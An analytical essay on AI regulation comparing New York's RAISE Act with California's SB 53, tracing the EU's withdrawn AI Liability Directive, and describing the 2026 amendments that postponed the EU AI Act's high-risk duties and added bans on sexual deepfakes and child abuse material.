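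The legislature cut the audit and the whistleblower section before the bill reached the governor. The version that passed in June, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains neither. Two law firms give different accounts. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the governor's amendments removed both, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the audit among the duties in the signed law.

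The June text also changed the maximum fines. Under the March text, the maximum for a first violation was 5 per cent of the total a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, rising to 15 per cent for later violations. The June text replaced these with $10 million and $30 million. The maximums are the same under both versions for a developer that had spent $200 million. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million for a first violation under the March text, and up to $10 million under the June text.

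The June bill still kept duties that California had given up. Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to put a written safety protocol into practice, publish a redacted copy and "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It could not release the model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

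### The bargaining in December

After a bill passes, New York's governor can negotiate changes with legislative leaders and the sponsors, sign the original bill, and rely on the legislature to enact the changes in a second bill, known as a chapter amendment. The legislature usually cooperates because the alternative is a veto.

In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul sent back a copy of the RAISE Act with the whole text crossed out. The replacement text was nearly identical to SB 53, according to people who had seen the document and spoke to Axios for *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. MultiState reports that she threatened a veto if the sponsors refused the changes. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes an apparent stalemate that ended in a compromise based on California's text, with some stronger terms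 added.

Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December. Legislators introduced the agreed replacement, New York Assembly bill A9449, on 6 January, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They repeal the original article and take effect on 1 January 2027. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on 19 March, so New York's ban on unsafe releases may technically have been in force for eight days.

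| Provision | RAISE, March 2025 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
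| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalties, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of computing costs | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million |

The sponsors' clearest gain was the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Hochul had offered California's 15 days and would have required a report only when an incident had definitely occurred. Under the final law, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York also adopted California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

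The final law replaced the sponsors' definition of an incident with California's narrower one. The June bill required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if there was demonstrable evidence that the theft increased the risk of critical harm. The final law requires no report until the theft has hurt someone.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its safety framework how it "approaches" each subject, while New York's RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The difference may matter if the attorney general accuses a company of publishing something too vague to comply. The July 2025 version of SB 53 had required "specific detail", but the September amendments removed that language, and New York then partly restored it.

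New York created an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the cybersecurity of financial companies. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies the company, its contacts and its main owners, and renewing it at least every two years. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. This registration doesn't require an official to approve the model itself, but it gives New York a developer-funded regulator much like the Frontier Model Division that California's legislators deleted from SB 1047.

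New York's office has wider powers than California's Office of Emergency Services. It can issue regulations to implement the law and, as Cooley notes, consider further reporting and publication requirements, while SB 53 grants no comparable general power. A smaller difference is how often developers must send summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer in California can choose any reasonable schedule, but one in New York needs the office's agreement for any schedule other than every three months.

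### What the sponsors gave up

The final law dropped both the ban on unsafe release and the duty to implement appropriate safeguards. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have argued that a model was too dangerous to release even if its developer had fully followed its own protocol. Under the final law, the developer decides what level of risk it will accept, and the state can penalise it for hiding that decision or departing from it. The June bill also expressly let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, while the final law's section on violations mentions only monetary penalties.

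The final law also replaced the sponsors' test for which companies owe the fullest duties with one based on revenue. City & State points out that many AI developers raise large sums from investors while earning little or nothing, and that a revenue test may miss Chinese companies, which generally earn less. Suppose an independent start-up with no revenue spends $400 million on computing power to train a single model with more than 10^26 operations. Under the June bill, it would have owed every duty. Under the final law, it must publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework and is exempt from the main civil penalties.

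California's definitions improved New York's law in one respect, by removing a cost test. The June bill covered a newly trained model only if its computing power cost more than $100 million, the same kind of test that would have let models escape SB 1047 as prices fell. The final law's threshold depends only on the number of computing operations. But the final law also drops a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. That clause had treated some distilled models as frontier models even if they fell below the computing threshold.

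Hochul reportedly wanted a flat maximum penalty of $1 million, as in California, so the $3 million maximum for later violations was a small concession to the sponsors. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a "large" developer, could be fined up to 0.2 per cent of that revenue for a first violation and 0.6 per cent for each later one. Under the June version, the maximums would have been 2 and 6 per cent. Either set of penalties would be negligible next to the revenue of the biggest technology companies.

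### Too vague, or too unwelcome

Hochul explained the rewrite in a memorandum accompanying her signature, writing that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is a fair criticism of the release ban. SB 1047 had listed factors for a court to weigh in judging reasonable care, but the June text neither defined an unreasonable risk nor listed such factors. A developer that misjudged whether a risk was unreasonable could still have owed $10 million. The duty to adopt "appropriate safeguards" was just as vague.

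Vagueness cannot explain the other changes. Penalties of $10 million and $1 million are equally specific, as are thresholds of $100 million in computing costs and $500 million in revenue. The legislature could also have answered the objection to the ban by defining the ban's terms.

Hochul's other argument, that states should have matching rules, applies to more of the changes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reports that when she signed the bill she said it created a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom had already presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. Matching rules save money for companies that operate in both states, but New York could match California only by accepting cuts that California had made for its own reasons. On 5 September, California's legislators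 stopped treating the theft of model weights as an incident in itself, and by December their wording was the starting point for New York's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports that the RAISE Act's sponsors had wanted to treat California's law as a floor.

Critics thought the industry had argued for uniformity before the governor did. Axios reports that AI companies had been urging New York to copy SB 53 and that lobbyists secured changes in that direction. Bloomberg Government, whose reporters saw Hochul's proposal, found in *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) that it removed key provisions the industry opposed. The American Prospect added that SB 53 had itself been weakened with input from OpenAI and other large technology companies, so the text Hochul offered already reflected their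 objections.

An industry-funded political action committee, Leading the Future, also ran advertisements against Bores, who was running for Congress, in the same week that Hochul sent back her rewrite. Fox News reported that Bores blamed the rewrite on pressure from Big Tech. After Hochul signed the bill, Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said that SB 53 had proved to be "merely a first step". Both sponsors had a political reason to make the opposition sound formidable and the outcome sound good.

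The timing and content of Hochul's proposal strongly suggest industry influence, but it is unclear from them whether the companies persuaded her or frightened her. Their pressure on the governor does not explain everything New York lost, because the audit and the whistleblower section were gone by June, when the bill was still with legislators who wanted a stronger law than California's. New York ended up with less whistleblower protection than the industry had already accepted in California.

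## The EU AI Liability Directive: a proposal withdrawn before negotiation

The AI Liability Directive dealt with what happens when a victim sues, whereas legislators in California and New York argued mainly about what developers should do before anyone is hurt. The European Commission proposed the directive on 28 September 2022, and member states would have had about two years to write it into national law. In February 2025, before the European Parliament or the Council had adopted a position, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

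### What the Commission had already left out

In 2020 the Parliament asked for strict liability for companies that operate high-risk AI systems, meaning that victims would not have to show that the company did anything wrong. The Commission's later public consultation drew 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported strict liability backed by compulsory insurance. Most businesses that replied thought it disproportionate, and businesses also warned against putting the whole burden of proof on defendants. Making proof somewhat easier for victims had more support, especially among smaller firms.

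The Commission chose the milder option, which left each country's rules on fault unchanged and altered only how victims could prove their case. It called this the "least interventionist tool" available. It put off strict liability and insurance to a review five years after the deadline for putting the directive into national law. The most demanding obligation was gone before there was an official text to amend, so a comparison of drafts starting in 2022 would miss its removal.

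### Two tools for people who sue

The proposal would have let courts order the developer or deployer of a high-risk system to hand over relevant evidence, even before the victim had sued. To get an order before suing, a victim would have had to ask the company for the evidence, be refused, and then give the court enough facts to make a claim plausible. Judges would have limited the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and could have restricted who saw trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed an order during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

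The other tool dealt with causation. A victim who sues for negligence normally has to prove the defendant's fault, the damage, and a causal link between them. When that link runs through an AI system, the victim has to prove both that the fault affected the system's output and that the output caused the damage. The Commission wanted courts to presume the first of these unless the defendant disproved it. The victim would still have had to prove the second, and usually the fault as well.

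The presumption would have applied only if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. Failing to file documents with an authority would not have been enough, because missing paperwork doesn't change what a system produces. If the defendant had developed a high-risk system, the victim would also have had to show a breach of certain duties in the EU AI Act, such as those on training data, human oversight or accuracy.

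For high-risk systems, a defendant could also defeat the presumption by showing that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to disclose their records. But a victim who won a disclosure order might lose the presumption as a result, a problem that Austria later raised. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

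### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a transport company uses software to score job applications and automatically rejects anyone who scores below 60. The developer's instructions tell employers to enter complete work histories, but the company's import tool drops every job held abroad. An applicant with ten years' experience therefore appears to have two, scores 48 and is rejected. The European Commission's *Commission Services analysis of the links* (2024) gives a similar example, in which an employer ignores the instructions on the quality of the data it enters about applicants.

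Under ordinary fault-based rules, she has to prove that the company entered bad data, that the missing years lowered her score, and that the lower score harmed her. She knows only that she was turned down, while the company holds the data and the scores. Whether she can get them before suing depends on where she lives. In the Council of the EU's *Comments from Member States* (2024), France and the Netherlands describe procedures that let courts order disclosure before a lawsuit in at least some circumstances. Belgium and Lithuania write that they have no such procedure.

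Under the directive, she could have asked the company for the data it had entered about her and gone to court if it refused. Her CV, the job advertisement and the speed of the rejection might have made her claim plausible. The missing years in the records would have proved that the company had not followed the instructions, a failure the proposal treated as fault. The court could then have presumed that this fault caused the low score. The company could have tried to rebut the presumption by running her full history through the software. If her score had risen only to 55, the missing years would not have changed the result, and her claim would probably have failed.

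If the score rose to 75, she would still have had to show what damage the rejection had caused her. Suppose 20 applicants passed the screening and the company hired one of them. With no other information, her chance of getting the job would have been about 5 per cent. National law would have determined whether losing that chance counted as damage. The directive would not have changed this step, though it might have been the hardest part of her case.

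A small change in the company's procedure might have taken her case outside the directive. The preamble excluded damage caused by a human decision if the AI system had only provided information or advice. If a recruiter had looked at the score of 48 and pressed the reject button, the company could have argued that a person made the decision. Belgium objected to this, quoting the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's warning that the exclusion "invites circumvention" by people who approve whatever the machine recommends. Verfassungsblog suggested that courts could have closed the gap by drawing on an earlier EU ruling about credit scores, at least where the system's advice had substantially shaped the human decision.

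The Czech government asked how the directive's new presumption would work alongside EU rules that already make proof easier for victims in some discrimination cases. It also asked whether discrimination claims depended on fault at all, since the directive covered only claims that did.

### Too complicated or not needed

Legislators set the proposal aside while they finished the AI Act, which supplied its definitions and many of the duties whose breach counted as fault. In July 2024 the Commission circulated a version updated to match the final Act. According to France, most member states had already expressed major reservations about continuing when they met on 17 May.

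In September the Parliament's research service published an impact study that the Legal Affairs Committee had requested. The study criticised the Commission's analysis of the policy options as insufficient, according to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*. It recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and other software, and discussed combining fault-based and strict liability. It also favoured a regulation, which would apply in every EU country without national legislation. LexBlog lists discrimination and pure economic loss (financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage) among the harms the study wanted covered.

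The study's ambitious proposals may have made governments more cautious. Denmark cited the idea of a general software liability law when it advised against going beyond the presumption, and it wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems. But Latvia cited the same study as a reason to consider strict liability, particularly for AI systems that the AI Act prohibits.

Fourteen governments submitted written comments in October. France wanted negotiations to stop, Sweden asked for the presumption rules to be removed, and Finland strongly opposed disclosure before a lawsuit. Only Croatia endorsed the presumption as drafted.

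Other governments thought the proposal offered victims too little. Austria called the relief for them "only minimal". The Netherlands supported the proposal's aims but feared that its conditions would make cases harder to prove than they already were under Dutch law. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or the steering may have failed after the software recognised it. The victim would have had to prove that the software was responsible before the presumption could help.

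Hungary, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, tried to save the presumption by simplifying it. Its draft, in the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024), removed the lists of AI Act breaches, the separate rules for high-risk systems and most of the other conditions. Once a victim had established fault, the court would have presumed that the fault influenced the AI system's output, but the victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

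This answered the complaint about complexity but exposed more companies to the presumption. It offered little to governments that saw no need for the directive. At a meeting on 11 November, many of these governments said the directive added nothing of value, with France, Italy and Denmark particularly vocal, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (2024).

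### The withdrawal and the attempts to stop it

The Parliament was also divided. The Legal Affairs Committee led on the proposal, and its rapporteur, the German centre-right member Axel Voss, wanted to continue. He argued that Europe had 27 different liability laws and that harmonising them need not burden companies. The Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee, which had to give an opinion, was more sceptical. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that in one of that committee's debates, a liberal member called the directive "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic", while social democrats and the radical left supported it.

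The Commission announced the planned withdrawal on 11 February 2025, in its work programme for the year. It said it saw "no foreseeable agreement" and left open whether it would make another proposal or choose a different approach. The Parliament and the Council had about six months to respond.

A week later, the party coordinators on the Internal Market committee voted to keep working on AI liability, Kroet (2025) reported. But on 20 May the committee voted 32 to 15 to adopt an opinion rejecting the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The opinion urged the Legal Affairs Committee to do the same. Voss's own group, the European People's Party, opposed the directive, as did the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots, according to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

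Voss had planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, and the full Parliament was to vote in February 2026. Poland, which held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025, had also expressed interest in continuing work on the proposal. Neither Voss's timetable nor Poland's interest changed the Commission's decision to withdraw it.

The European Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, according to its notice *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), which was published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 6 October. The gap between approval and publication explains why sources disagree about when the withdrawal became final. A Commission spokesperson confirmed it to Euronews in July, but the European Parliament dates it to October, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* gives 6 October.

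On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. Verfassungsblog had predicted in May that the EU's Court of Justice would probably uphold the withdrawal unless the Commission had not adequately justified it.

### Why the Commission gave up

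Governments' doubts are the best-documented explanation for the withdrawal. One of their main arguments was that the revised Product Liability Directive already did much of what the AI Liability Directive was meant to do. The revised directive, which the Commission proposed on the same day as the AI Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, including software. Bertuzzi's *France leads charge in effort to torpedo EU's AI Liability Directive* (2024) lists this overlap among the opponents' main objections, along with conflicts with national rules and a lack of court cases.

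The two proposals partly overlapped. They used similar tools, but the Commission had designed them for different kinds of claim, and its July 2024 analysis gave examples of cases that only the AI Liability Directive would help with. The overlap argument could still persuade governments that thought product liability covered enough.

Fatigue after the AI Act is harder to document as a cause. Sasdelli reports that diplomats had been indifferent to the proposal since its publication, which suggests that fatigue was not the only cause. Some governments wanted to see how overlapping laws worked before adding another. The Czech government wrote that it was difficult to judge whether the rules were necessary without any experience of such cases. These comments could reflect fatigue, but a cautious civil-law ministry might write the same about any new liability rule.

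The Commission's drive to simplify regulation and make European companies more competitive better explains the timing. The withdrawal notice has 32 entries, of which 27 are older than the AI Liability Directive, including a regulation on electronic privacy proposed in 2017. The Commission had evidently been willing to leave blocked proposals pending for years. In 2025 it withdrew many at once, in a programme that promised less red tape. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner responsible for relations with legislators, said the Commission had "serious doubts" that such files would progress that year, according to Lexis+.

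The Commission also considered factors other than deadlock when it withdrew proposals. Kroet reports in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that the same notice withdrew a regulation on patents essential to technical standards, even though the Parliament had already agreed its position on it.

The AI Liability Directive was an odd target for a campaign to help business, given the Commission's own earlier reasoning. In 2022 the Commission estimated that the proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, mainly by reducing legal uncertainty. It cited a survey in which 43 per cent of companies planning to adopt AI named liability as an obstacle. Verfassungsblog argued that the benefit to companies was less certain, because they would still have needed advice on each country's tort law, and concluded that the withdrawal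 hurt victims more than businesses.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also defended the withdrawal on the grounds that member states would have applied the directive in different ways. The objection is fair, since the directive left so much to national law, but withdrawing it left 27 national systems in place. It is a better argument for adopting a regulation instead, as the research service recommended.

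Voss blamed industry lobbying. He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission had "caved" to large technology companies afraid of being held accountable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's European branch welcomed the withdrawal, but although this shows what the industry wanted, it doesn't show that lobbying caused the Commission's decision.

Others suspected American pressure. The Commission published its work programme in the same week as the AI Action Summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU technology rules and met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Tiemo Wölken, a German social democrat in the Parliament, asked for documents about the withdrawal and sued the Commission when it did not provide them. His lawsuit might produce evidence of American influence, but the timing alone is weak evidence because most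 governments already had major reservations in May 2024, before Vance took office. Verfassungsblog said US opposition may have played a part, but noted that the proposal's prospects were poor before the summit.

The governments' resistance is enough to explain why the directive was likely to fail, and the simplification programme probably explains why the Commission withdrew it in 2025 instead of waiting for Voss's report. The forecast of "no foreseeable agreement" was plausible, but the Parliament and the Council never tested it in negotiations.

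### What product liability covers instead

The Council adopted the revised Product Liability Directive on 10 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Directive on liability for defective products by Council of EU*, and member states must apply it from December 2026. It keeps versions of both tools, disclosure of evidence and presumptions that ease proof. It is stricter than the withdrawn proposal in one respect, in that victims must show that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Manufacturers therefore remain strictly liable, as they have been under an EU directive since 1985, while the milder rule for other defendants was withdrawn.

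In its July 2024 analysis, the Commission illustrates how the two directives differ with an AI-equipped street-cleaning robot that hits a pushchair and injures a child. If the robot was defective, the parents can claim against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. If the cleaning company operated it carelessly, they have to sue the company under national law, where the AI Liability Directive would have made causation easier to prove. If the robot instead damages a police car, the police cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can use it.

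| | AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be sued | Anyone at fault, including deployers | The manufacturer, or certain other businesses if it is outside the EU |
| Basis of the claim | Fault | A defective product |
| Who can claim | Individuals, companies and public bodies | Individuals |
| Harm covered | Whatever national law compensates | Death, injury, and damage to property or data, with exclusions for professional use |
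| Discrimination or purely financial loss | Yes, if national law compensates it | No |
| Court-ordered evidence before a lawsuit | Yes, for high-risk systems | No |

The last two rows matter most for the systems that decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, because their mistakes seldom cause physical injury. In another of the Commission's examples, a person pays too much for life insurance because an AI system learned to discriminate from faulty training data. The Product Liability Directive gives that person no claim, since the loss is purely financial. It also does not cover violations of privacy. Even for injuries, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale. That defence could be important for AI systems, whose faults are often hard to predict.

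The rejected applicant has no claim under the Product Liability Directive because the transport company did not make the software and her loss is financial. She can still sue under national law, and Peter Craddock, a lawyer, told the IAPP that differences between national systems do not usually lead to very different outcomes. But she would have to find out what data the company entered and prove that it changed her score. The withdrawn directive might not have helped her much in its first years, because it relied heavily on records that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and legislators have since postponed those requirements to December 2027.

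## The EU AI Act: high-risk duties postponed, new bans added

The EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, in June 2024. The Act's chapter on high-risk systems sets rules for how companies must build, test and document software like the transport company's. In July 2026, another law postponed much of this chapter and banned two more uses of AI.

### What the high-risk chapter requires

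The chapter covers stand-alone systems used in listed fields, such as recruitment, education, credit, policing and migration. It also covers systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act calls developers "providers".

Software that screens job applicants is a stand-alone system. Before selling it, the developer must identify and reduce its risks, check the training data for bias, and write technical documentation. The software must keep logs, allow a person to oversee it, and be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The developer must also run a quality-management system and assess whether the software complies with the Act. Developers of most stand-alone systems can do this assessment themselves, but many products need a certificate from an outside body. After the sale, the developer must monitor the software and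 report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

The employer, as the deployer, must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. It must also make sure that any data it controls are relevant and representative. The transport company would probably have breached this duty, because its import tool dropped every job held abroad. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance, must also assess a system's effects on people's rights before they first use it.

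### The missing standards

Many of these duties are open-ended. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but doesn't say what is appropriate for recruitment software or how to measure it. EU product law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed a standard and published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

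The standards were late. The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes this partly to the size and diversity of the committee, which had to reach consensus, and partly to requests for standards in areas with no established practice. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members thought the shortcut could undermine consensus.

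Companies could have complied without the standards, which are voluntary, by showing in other ways that they met the Act's requirements. But they would have had to guess what authorities would accept, and might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, called harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

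National governments were also late. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that consultations revealed delays in appointing the authorities that enforce the Act and the bodies that certify products. Manufacturers that need an outside certificate cannot fix these delays themselves.

### From a movable date to a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The high-risk duties would have applied to developers of stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and to developers of systems built into products after twelve months. Without that confirmation, the duties would still have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

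Parliament and the Council rejected the movable date and turned those two deadlines into fixed starting dates. The trade group CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had asked for fixed dates. The change gave companies certainty but ruled out an earlier start. Under the movable date, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that the tools were ready, the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun that August, four months before the date legislators chose.

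The two institutions settled most of their positions in March 2026. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that they still disagreed about the list of product laws attached to the Act. They reached agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*.

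Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It approved the final text on 16 June by a narrower margin, 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The Council approved it on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July.

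| Provision | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 | Movable, 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | From 2 August 2027 | Movable, 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments and the Commission encourage it | Companies must take supporting measures |
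| Registering systems that developers consider exempt | Required | Not required | Required, with less information |
| Sensitive data for bias checks | If strictly necessary, high-risk systems only | If necessary, all systems | If strictly necessary, all systems |
| AI in machinery | Act applies directly | Act applies directly | Similar duties to be added to machinery law |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

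Legislators did not postpone the duty to report serious incidents. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and they postponed the rules that define those systems, so developers of stand-alone systems probably don't have to report incidents under this duty until December 2027.

### What Parliament and the Council restored

Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from ending companies' duty to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. This duty had applied since February 2025 and did not depend on any technical standard.

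Parliament insisted on keeping an AI literacy duty for companies, and the final law largely adopts its wording, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. A company that runs a poor training course may therefore comply. Under the 2024 text, an authority could have asked whether the staff had learned enough.

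The dispute over registration concerned systems that developers themselves judge exempt from the high-risk rules. Software used in recruitment, for instance, may be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task. The 2024 Act lets developers make that judgement but requires them to register the system in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement. Civil society groups, the EU's data protection authorities and the Standing Committee of European Doctors objected, and both Parliament and the Council kept it.

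They did shorten the form, so developers no longer have to summarise publicly why they consider a system exempt or list the countries where they sell it. Developers must still document their reasoning, and national authorities can ask to see it. A journalist or a rejected applicant can find out that a developer claimed an exemption and on which ground, but not how it justified the claim.

Other concessions to business met little resistance. The Act already made some duties lighter for small and medium-sized companies, and the amendment extends several of these concessions to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and either up to €150 million in turnover or up to €129 million in assets. They can use simpler technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. For most breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3 per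 cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small mid-caps it is now whichever is lower. This cuts the maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million from €15 million to €3 million. The lower maximum does not apply to fines for banned practices.

Parliament wanted to go further than the Commission on AI in products. According to Cuatrecasas, Parliament proposed removing all the listed product laws from the Act's direct scope and regulating the AI through those laws instead. The final text does this only for machinery. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission can lift individual duties where a product law already gives at least the same protection.

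The amendment also strengthened enforcement. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as chatbots. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to systems, and impose fines, including daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on companies that refuse to cooperate. National authorities remain responsible for some fields, including policing, border control and critical infrastructure.

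### Duties that kept their dates

Legislators did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of these models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. For the most capable models, developers must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on schedule on 2 August 2026, Cooley notes.

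The difference in treatment between general-purpose models and high-risk systems supports the official explanation for the delay. Developers of general-purpose models could follow a code of practice that the Commission had endorsed, while developers of high-risk systems were still waiting for their standards. But timing may also explain the difference, since postponing a duty that has not begun is easier than suspending one that companies already follow.

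Most of the Act's transparency rules also kept their original date. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Developers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, though those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The Commission had proposed six extra months for them and Parliament three, and the agreed extension was four.

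### Two new bans

Neither ban was in the Commission's proposal. In early 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). By March both Parliament and the Council wanted to prohibit AI systems that generate such images.

One ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The other covers child sexual abuse material. A company using an AI system breaks the law only if it uses the system to make such material. A developer breaks it by selling a system meant to make the material. A developer also breaks it by selling a system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without major technical changes.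 Developers of general image generators therefore have to take precautions too. The preamble suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output.

This is a ban on unsafe release that depends on a judgement about what is reasonable, much like the one New York's governor rejected as too vague. The EU's ban is narrower because it covers only the harmful output it names. It was also a response to a scandal with identifiable victims, whereas New York's legislators were trying to prevent disasters that had not happened.

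Legislators gave companies just over four months from publication to comply with the new bans and made no exception for existing systems. They evidently did not think developers needed a harmonised standard before they could be expected to take reasonable precautions, although preventing one kind of output is a much smaller task than meeting the whole high-risk chapter. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement may be uneven at first. A week before the bans took effect, 81 members of Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing them.

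### A pause or a step towards repeal

Even the two members who steered the amendment through Parliament described it differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said they were "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said they had extended some deadlines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture".

The text mostly supports McNamara. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the underlying duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, are unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems. Raposo wanted those duties cut but agrees that they survived, dismissing the changes as "more cosmetic than real".

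The amendment still did more than fix a technical problem. The Commission justified skipping an impact assessment by saying that its changes were "technical in nature". Late standards are a good reason to move the start date, but they don't explain the changes to the rules on staff training, the public database and fines for mid-sized companies, which were choices about how much to ask of business. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reports that critics saw the deal as Europe giving in to large technology companies.

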